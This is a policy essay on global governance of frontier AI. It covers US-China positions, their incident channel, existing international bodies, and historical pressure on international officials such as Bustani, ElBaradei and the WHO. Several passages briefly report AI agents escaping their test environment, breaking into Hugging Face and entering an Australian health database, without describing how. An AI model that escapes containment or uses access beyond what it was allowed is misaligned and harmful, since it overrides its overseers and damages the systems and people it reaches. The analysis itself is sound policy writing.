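Kratsios had two main reasons, which MeriTalk reported in more detail. The first was democratic accountability. He said Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. The second was prosperity, which he thought would come from sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not from a global regulator. At home, he said, his government was working with frontier developers on testing new models, had set up clearinghouses to coordinate work on software flaws, and had clarified which existing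 laws the police could use against harmful uses of AI.

The accountability argument has some force, because voters can remove a legislator but not an international official, though it works badly for harms that cross borders. An OpenAI agent entered Australians' health database, but Australians can't vote out the American officials who decide how strictly to supervise the company's tests.

Donald Trump himself had focused on winning in his speech to the General Assembly the day before. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he wouldn't stifle AI's growth, and he dismissed warnings that it could kill everyone. In the terms of the race models, he thinks the prize is huge and the expected loss from a catastrophe is small, and a government with those beliefs is in a prisoner's dilemma.

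The American refusal predates these events. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* summarises a Council debate in September 2025 at which the American representative rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. He also argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". Supporters of a strong international body should answer this last point, because whoever controlled an organisation that could stop any AI project would hold a great deal of power.

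The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two meetings and didn't change the American position on global rules, though it may have changed the tone a little. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology almost entirely good but said it had some bad elements that needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. In the same speech, he said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

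### What China asks for

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used much of his speech on 23 September to attack the United States without naming it. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge and pursue "digital hegemony", dpa-AFX reported. He argued that rival technology blocs hold back smaller nations and lead to incompatible systems and standards, which endanger global security. He asked countries to cooperate and to promote open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He said the technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

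China prefers to do this through the UN. When the General Assembly created its scientific panel and a forum for governments in 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed both as platforms for building consensus, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). On 24 November 2026, Fu called the UN the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also warned governments against "overstretching the concept of national security", apparently referring to American export controls on advanced chips, and against using a technological lead to interfere in other states' internal affairs.

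China supports international institutions more than the United States does, but it isn't clear that this extends to an institution that could restrain China. If global rules require consensus, China can block any rule it dislikes. Inspectors would have to enter Chinese data centres, and a government that puts so much weight on sovereignty could easily call this interference. Fu's support for open-source AI raises another difficulty. Open-source models would give poorer countries access to AI without making them dependent on an American company, but once a developer releases a model for download, nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

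Chinese leaders do talk about safety. Xi Jinping said at the White House in September that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. But neither he nor Fu asked anyone to slow down. Trump wrote before that meeting that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. That was Trump's description, and Beijing has obvious reasons not to confirm it while presenting itself as the champion of global governance. Still, everything Xi and Fu asked for is compatible with developing AI at full speed.

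Each government's view of global rules matches its position in AI development. The leading country objects to rules that could make it lose its lead, while the country behind it, which is short of advanced chips, objects to barriers and monopolies. Their arguments may still be right, but neither government has yet supported a measure that would require it to give up much.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

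The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to deal with each other than with a global body. On 20 September in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Trump and Xi accepted a version of it in Washington later that week. A White House fact sheet announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

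Trump quickly set limits, telling reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He added that the country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to a rival. This is a concern for relative gains, which would apply even to an exchange that made both countries safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that was worried enough about losing control of AI would pause, but Trump has given no sign of being that worried.

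In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also warned that their interests wouldn't always coincide.

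The alert channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent gave no start date and didn't explain how officials would handle an alert. As Stan pointed out, the September fact sheet had also left open what counts as an incident. This gap matters because most of the difficult cases are unclear at first. Hugging Face, for instance, didn't initially know whose model had attacked it. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese government network, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had sent it. A quick message could prevent a dangerous mistake, but Washington would probably have to learn about the incident from the company behind the agent first.

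The channel also does little about the race, because rivals in a stag hunt need assurance before anything goes wrong, and an alert comes afterwards. Comparing test methods comes closer to providing that assurance, although a state can explain how it would test a model without showing that it tested its latest one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Xi asked for coordination to prevent AI security risks, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that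 humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

If Bessent's account is right, this is the most substantial result of the talks so far. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding would cover far more. It would also be much harder to interpret, because an officer who approves a machine's list of a hundred targets is "involved" in the decision, and so is one who examines each target. Without a published text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken its word.

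The meeting also took place during a new dispute over American limits on chip sales. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that progress was easier on agricultural trade than on AI or export controls, and that easy results might build trust. The newspaper expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

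In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration that doesn't deal with AI oversight but criticises the International Criminal Court "and other similar institutions", which it says must not abuse their jurisdiction, according to The American Conservative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin End Summit With ‘Joint Declaration of Peace’*. They also promised to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the declaration's decisions. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told The Korea Times that the most interesting part was the hostility to international norms and courts. The dispute was about criminal trials, and a government might accept data-centre inspections while refusing to let foreign judges try its officials. Still, three permanent members of the Security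 Council had put in writing their dislike of international bodies with authority over them.

### Paris and Bridgetown

Other governments kept working on wider agreements. On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*). Two weeks later, the French president Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles.

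The Paris pledges are close to the first two demands of the Finnish-Norwegian call. Their advantage over the call is that companies that build frontier models took part, but a company can abandon a pledge when a competitor gets ahead.

Macron gave these figures in a video message to an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't carry out these measures alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports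 that he asked governments to develop the framework within a year.

A year is very little time. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, took about two years to negotiate its AI convention, and most of the governments involved already shared a human-rights treaty and a court. Guterres would leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure. A framework could also be much weaker than the institution Finland and Norway had in mind, because states can adopt common principles without creating a body to check whether they follow them.

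Guterres argued that the UN should lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Small states have a particular reason to agree, since they often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them, according to Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and thought this should be a condition of buying it.

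Much of the summit was about development. Its closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on, to give each country a basic amount of compute. Guterres has proposed a global fund for similar purposes. Such offers may bring in governments that worry more about being left behind than about losing control of AI. They could also dominate the agenda, since governments can agree much more easily on who should receive chips than on when a company should stop a training run.

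The Finnish-Norwegian call, the Paris pledges, Guterres's proposals and the American-Chinese channel all involve telling others about serious incidents, but they differ in who is told. The United States and China have promised to tell each other, while Guterres wants countries to share near misses as well, so that everyone can learn from them. Reporting is attractive because it places little burden on a government and helps it directly, so it suits the kind of separate agreement that Barrett favoured for climate.

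### The bodies that already exist

A new institution would join at least four existing bodies or agreements on AI, along with an organisation that China has proposed.

| Body | Task | Members | How it decides | Power over a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess research on AI | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | The experts settle their own reports | None, but it can publish unwelcome findings |
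| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss policy | All UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | Its co-chairs summarise the discussion | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Improve and compare tests | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Voluntary cooperation | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Cooperate on development, access and rules | States that choose to join | Consultation between members | None in the proposal |
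| Council of Europe AI convention | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it | Members meet in a Conference of the Parties | Legal duties, with no outside enforcement |

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them for three years, with no more than two from any one country. They write an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Opposition from the United States, the world's leading AI power, didn't stop the panel. But the vote didn't require the United States to do anything, and the panel has no power to demand records from an American company.

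The panel can still raise matters that a government would rather avoid. The Center on International Cooperation notes that, just as the General Assembly opened in September, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The brief is useful, although it came two months after the incident, when OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published their own accounts.

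The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments meet once a year, joined by companies, researchers and civil society, and the co-chairs write up the discussion. The first meeting took place in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The dialogue is therefore far more representative than a meeting of the states with frontier developers, but it can't adopt binding rules. The Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses of AI.

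The safety institutes are national bodies that study and test AI models. Ten of them formed an international network in November 2024, representing Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They run joint tests and compare their methods. This matters because governments can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold if two institutes test it and get different results. The network has since replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and the American and British institutes have dropped "safety" from theirs.

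The United States objects to global governance, but its membership shows that it is willing to compare tests with friendly countries in a network that can't give it orders. China is not a member, so the two leading AI powers have no shared institute for testing. The exchange of methods that Bessent described could partly fill this gap.

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would help countries work together on innovation, spread access to AI and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. They stressed consultation and equality between states, and didn't propose giving the organisation powers to inspect or punish members. Common standards could still matter if many countries adopted them, because they would influence which models those countries buy. But an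 organisation founded and hosted by either China or the United States would struggle to convince the other country that it was impartial.

The Council of Europe's convention is the only item in the table that imposes legal duties on states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. The United States signed it under Biden, but a signature without ratification doesn't oblige a state to carry out a treaty. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They report to a Conference of the Parties, which includes all of them, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They can leave by giving notice.

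The convention exempts much of what an international body for frontier AI would want to oversee. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still follow international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. It also doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and lawyers could argue about whether that exception applied. For private companies, governments can either apply the convention's duties or take other measures that serve the same purpose.

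The national security exemption is likely to cover more systems as AI improves. As AI systems get better at finding software flaws or planning military operations, a government can more plausibly claim that its most capable systems serve its national security. These systems could also do the most damage abroad. The convention gives no international inspector or court the job of reviewing such claims, so the decision rests largely with the government making them.

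None of these five can make a member stop doing something. The Security Council can in principle, because it can impose binding measures on any UN member if it finds a threat to international peace. France's argument in September would bring frontier AI within that power. The Council could then order a small state to close a data centre, but not the United States or China, which are permanent members and can veto the resolution.

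Of the existing bodies, the scientific panel is the most able to act without a powerful government's consent. The United States voted against appointing its members but can't block its reports. How much this helps depends on whether the panel's 40 experts are willing to publish findings that governments dislike. Those governments voted them into their seats, and the experts may hope for another term.

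## Can international officials act against the states that appoint and pay them?

International officials sometimes contradict a powerful government and keep their jobs. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States, which had claimed there was one, invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. It then tried to replace the IAEA head, but he won a new term in 2005. In April 2002, however, the United States persuaded enough member states to vote out José Bustani, who ran the chemical weapons inspectorate. Both men had the same legal guarantee of independence, so the different outcomes must have had another cause.

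### What the law promises

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. The IAEA's statute has a nearly identical clause, and the head of the agency promises in its *Oath of Office* not to seek or accept such instructions.

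These clauses protect officials from individual governments, but not from the members acting together. The IAEA's statute places the Director General under the authority and control of the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed in Gevorgyan's *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), described the Director General as a staff member whom the member states fund and instruct. The head of an AI body could therefore refuse an order from Washington or Beijing, but would have to obey a lawful order from a board that the two had won over.

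The idea of an independent international staff is about a century old. The first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave it nine national secretaries, each with assistants from his own country. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, recruited an international staff instead. Dag Hammarskjöld, then the UN's Secretary-General, recounted this history in a 1961 lecture at Oxford, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He was defending his own conduct as well as the principle of an independent staff. The Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in the Congo, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had reportedly said that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

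Hammarskjöld partly agreed with Khrushchev. He accepted that officials have convictions, but thought they could keep those convictions out of their decisions, as judges do. He didn't think officials could avoid controversy, because governments often passed resolutions so vague that whoever carried them out had to take a side. For example, in 1960 the Security Council asked him to give military help to the Congo's central government, which then split into factions that each claimed to be the government.

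AI officials would soon face a similar problem. If states agreed to meet whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, the secretariat would have to decide whether an ambiguous test result counted, and either answer would anger somebody.

### Agents and experts

Political scientists often study international bodies with principal-agent theory, which economists use for relationships such as that between shareholders and a manager. A principal hands a task to an agent who has more time or knowledge, but the agent may have its own goals, and the principal can't watch everything it does. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) treats member states as the principal and the international body as the agent. It defines agency slack as independent action by the agent that the principal doesn't want. States try to limit slack by writing detailed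 rules, demanding reports, choosing staff carefully, having other bodies check the agent's work, and threatening punishment.

The member states are a collective principal, which means they have to agree before they can give new orders. Officials therefore have the most freedom when the members are divided. Rivalry between the United States and China might protect the staff of an AI body, since each might block the other's attempts to punish an official. But the two governments would also have to agree on whom to appoint, and they might choose someone unlikely to trouble either of them.

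In this theory, an official who defies the member states is usually a problem for them to solve. But someone who wants an AI body to put collective safety first may hope its officials will defy the member states when those states prefer their national interests.

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued instead that officials have their own authority, because governments see them as impartial experts and because officials help define the problems that governments discuss. If every government trusted an AI body's tests, its staff could influence what counts as a dangerous model without disobeying anyone. This would be difficult while most of the expertise is inside AI companies.

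Officials who are independent of governments can still fail the people their organization is meant to protect. Barnett and Finnemore also warned that officials can become attached to their own routines. In their account of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, UN staff were so committed to peacekeeping rules, which required neutrality and the consent of the parties, that they thought staying out was the right decision.

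Two of the four main ways governments can pressure international officials are through appointments and funding. In November 1996, the United States vetoed a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council voted for it, and he had to leave. A state that provides much of the budget can also withhold its dues or attach conditions to its voluntary contributions.

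Governments can also lend ("second") their own employees to an international body. A seconded official expects to return to the government, which will decide on their next promotion. Hammarskjöld valued such people for short technical tasks, but thought a secretariat would be under serious strain if they made up more than about a third of it. An AI body would be tempted to go well beyond a third, because national AI institutes already employ many of the people it would need.

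Finally, some bodies exist only as long as members renew their mandate. A UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea for 15 years, and in its last years it examined reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed a month later.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first Director-General. The member states renewed his term by acclamation in May 2000, a year early. In early 2002, the United States asked him to resign, and he refused.

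According to Brugger's *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (2002), Washington accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and of treating member states badly, and a US official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his deputy. The OPCW could afford only 55% of the inspections it had planned for that year. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget. Trevor Findlay, who directed VERTIC, a London research group specialising in verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" and partly blamed unpaid American dues, but he also thought the OPCW's management left a lot to be desired (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General*, 2002).

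Bustani believed that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership would have sent his inspectors there, and if they had found nothing, the case for war would have been weaker. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state who had told him to go, ridiculed this explanation in 2013, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. But in March 2002, Bolton's office had accused Bustani of seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq, according to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal. Bolton's former deputy, Avis Bohlen, also said that others in Washington thought Bustani had overstepped on Iraq and other matters. Iraq was therefore one of the complaints against him, though nobody has shown that it was decisive.

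The United States first tried the OPCW's Executive Council, where 17 members supported a motion of no confidence, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all Council members. The United States then asked for a special session of the full membership. On 22 April 2002, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count in that vote, so the motion passed, though it would have failed under the Council's rule.

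| Rule for removal | Votes needed | Result with 48 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes for and against | 37 of 55 | Removed |
| Majority, counting abstentions | 50 of 98 | Stays |
| Two thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | Stays |

Some of the states that abstained might have voted to remove him if their votes had been needed. But the rule let them stay out of the dispute, and their abstentions helped the American side.

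Money probably mattered too. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and together with Japan it paid almost half. Diplomats told the Star-Advertiser's reporter that the United States had threatened to stop paying and warned that Japan and others would follow. A government that valued the OPCW's work could reasonably have decided to give up the director to save the organisation. Threats to withhold funding are effective because they can sway even states that disagree with the government making them.

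Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his removal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, according to the pleadings reprinted in Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal* (2003). In July 2003, the tribunal ruled for Bustani. The judges found the reasons given for his dismissal extremely vague. They held that if members could dismiss a director whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the director had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body.

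The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary until May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He hadn't asked for his job back. The OPCW's members had given it to Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina almost a year before the ruling (Gordon, *New OPCW Head Appointed*, 2002), and the United States had since invaded Iraq. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the cost fell on all its members and not on the government that had organised the removal. The ruling gives later officials a useful precedent, but it would hardly deter a government that wants a director gone before a particular decision.

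### The IAEA and Iraq

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian diplomat, had led the IAEA since 1997. In January 2003, two months after inspectors returned to Iraq, he told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme but needed a few more months to be sure (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). By 7 March, the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, according to Security Council records.

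Two of the main claims against Iraq were that it had tried to buy uranium from Niger and that it might have wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's staff compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents behind the Niger claim with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They concluded that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

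The team studied Iraqi designs, purchase records and minutes of meetings to find out what the tubes were for. These documents supported Iraq's explanation that it wanted the tubes for rockets. The team also thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned them for centrifuges. ElBaradei told the Council that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived programme, and that his team would continue inspecting.

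The inspectors had not changed that conclusion when they left Iraq on 17 March, before the invasion, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. Investigators the United States sent after the invasion also found no revived nuclear programme. ElBaradei and his staff had judged the evidence correctly and independently, but the United States didn't need their agreement to go to war.

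ElBaradei did have some advantages. The Security Council had given his inspectors strong rights of access, he could present his findings in person at a public meeting, and powerful governments such as France, Germany and Russia, which had proposed longer inspections, wanted to hear them. It's easier to contradict one great power when others are on your side, and an AI body might not have this help if Washington and Beijing both wanted to keep building AI.

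The United States then tried to stop ElBaradei from getting a third term. American officials argued that the head of a UN agency should serve only two, but diplomats thought the real objection was to his positions on Iraq and Iran, according to Reuters' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Unanimously Approves Third Term for Mohamed ElBaradei* (2005). JURIST's *US urged to drop opposition to re-appointment of IAEA head* (2005) mentions reports that the United States had bugged his phones to find grounds for removing him.

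In principle, ElBaradei was easier to get rid of than Bustani. By tradition, a candidate steps aside if fewer than two thirds of the Board support him, so the United States needed only about 11 other members to block ElBaradei, as Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* explains. It also paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget. But France, Germany and several developing countries backed him, and nobody would stand against him. The United States gave up, and the Board recommended him by consensus in June 2005, according to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*. The full membership approved him by acclamation that September, as RFE/RL's *IAEA Head Appointed To Third Term* (2005) reported.

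Support from other members therefore protected ElBaradei better than the rules did. Many European governments had voted with the United States against Bustani. But by 2005, the failure to find nuclear weapons in Iraq had shown that ElBaradei was right. An official who warns about AI may never get such proof. If governments heed the warning and nothing happens, the official can look like an alarmist. If they ignore it and a catastrophe follows, the official's reappointment will no longer matter.

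### Two epidemics

The World Health Organization (WHO) was much bolder with China in 2003 than in early 2020, although it had more formal power in 2020.

When SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2003, the international health rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They gave the WHO no explicit power to warn travellers away from a place because of a new disease, but it did so anyway. On 2 April, it advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong. On 23 April, it extended the advice to Beijing, the Chinese province of Shanxi and Toronto.

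Its experts also publicly challenged China's figures, estimating that Beijing had between 100 and 200 cases when the official count was 37. Within days, the Chinese government raised the count to more than 300 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. Canada protested strongly too, and the WHO lifted its advice on Toronto after a week. WHO officials cited a fall in new cases, but it's hard to tell how much Canada's complaint influenced them.

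In 2005, governments revised the rules so that the WHO's Director-General could declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts, and the organisation could act on information that didn't come from governments. The WHO used these powers cautiously in January 2020, as a new coronavirus spread in Wuhan, China. On 14 January, it passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that people were infecting one another. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, didn't declare an emergency. He declared one on 30 January, two days after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, and he praised China's response and advised against restrictions on travel and trade.

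In June 2020, the Associated Press published extracts from recordings of internal WHO meetings in which officials complained that China was holding back information, while the organisation was praising China in public. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one.

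The directors' reelection prospects may explain part of the change. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led the WHO in 2003, had already announced that she wouldn't seek a second term, while Tedros was in his first term and could stand again in 2022. China's funding doesn't explain the change, because the United States was the WHO's largest donor.

Access to information was probably at least as important. By April 2003, SARS had reached Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, so the WHO could learn about it without China's help. In January 2020, nearly all the cases were in China, and the WHO might have lost the little information it was getting if it had quarrelled publicly with the government. Tedros's defenders can point out that an international team did get into China in February. Like the WHO in 2020, an AI body would usually have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer and government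 that held the evidence.

### When governments edit the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) offers a test of independence that doesn't depend on whether officials are dismissed. Governments must approve its short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, but they accept the long technical chapters without rewriting them.

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter to the IPCC's organisers that government representatives had removed nearly 75% of the text in his part of the summary, including most of the explanations and examples. One or two countries could sometimes get a sentence deleted, because a single objection could hold up the whole summary. Governments also removed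 charts of emissions by country income group, which could have affected the argument over who should cut most.

The full report kept both the charts and the explanations. The rule that changes must agree with that report seems to have worked, since Stavins complained about omissions, not errors. But a minister is much more likely to read 30 pages than 1,000, and a summary can mislead by leaving things out. If an AI body used the same procedure, the government of a frontier developer might not need to dispute a finding that its company's tests were inadequate, because it could object until the sentence was removed from the summary.

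Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that governments can't easily disown a text they have approved. The record is mixed. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

Governments can also choose who leads a scientific panel. On 19 April 2002, three days before the vote on Bustani, they voted by 76 to 49 to replace the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, with Rajendra Pachauri, whom the United States supported. Watson, an atmospheric chemist, had spoken forcefully about the need to cut emissions. The UN's AI panel could face the same pressure, since governments vote on its members.

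### Measuring the pressure

Famous disputes may not be typical, so economists have looked for signs of political pressure in large datasets. Several studies use the UN Security Council's temporary seats. Ten of the Council's 15 members serve two-year terms, during which their votes are more valuable to the great powers. If an international body treats a country better during its term, politics is a likely reason.

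*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid countries received while on the Council with what they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% when countries were on the Council. The UN increase came mainly from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, whose head has always been an American.

*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2015) covers up to 314 loan agreements between the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Countries on the United Nations Security Council received about 30% fewer loan conditions than other borrowers. The IMF's board, where member states' votes are weighted by their financial contributions, approves these loans, so the result doesn't show that the staff were biased.

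An earlier study, *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008), came closer to testing the staff's own judgement. It examined forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts, and so did countries that owed the IMF more relative to the size of their economies. Forecasting inflation leaves room for judgement, as does estimating the risk from an AI system. But inflation forecasts can be checked against the true figure a year later, a safeguard that estimates of catastrophe lack.

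All three studies use historical data in which other factors also varied, and none is about inspectors. They suggest that pressure is common and usually moderate, which makes it harder to notice than the removal of a director.

Pressure to favour a government can come from inside an organisation. In 2021, the law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered data in the 2018 edition of the Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th, at a time when the Bank's leaders wanted China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The investigators described pressure from the Bank's own senior managers. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were altered, denied improper pressure, and the Bank stopped publishing the ranking. If the investigators were right, a rule like Article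 100 of the UN Charter would have helped little, since managers can please a government without receiving instructions from it.

### Protections for an AI body

An official who serves a single long term has no need to please governments to win reappointment. According to Hammarskjöld, the founders of the UN rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because they thought it too short for an independent role. The Independent Panel recommended a single seven-year term for the head of the WHO. Bustani's removal shows that a fixed term also needs a strict rule for ending it early. An AI body could allow removal only if independent judges find grave misconduct and two thirds of all members then vote for it. Members would then have to keep a poor manager for years, which is a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

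Assessed dues, which members pay according to a formula, are safer than voluntary gifts because donors can't attach their own priorities to the money. They made up only about a sixth of the WHO's budget in 2020 and 2021, and its members later agreed to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–31. Assessed dues don't prevent threats, though, since the OPCW already relied on them when the United States threatened it. An AI body would also need a reserve and a limit on what any one member pays. If no state paid more than 10%, the body could lose its two largest payers and keep at least 80% of its income, whereas the OPCW would have lost almost half. Middle powers would have to pay more to make up the difference, and the bill could be large because the body would need staff with skills for which AI companies pay very high salaries.

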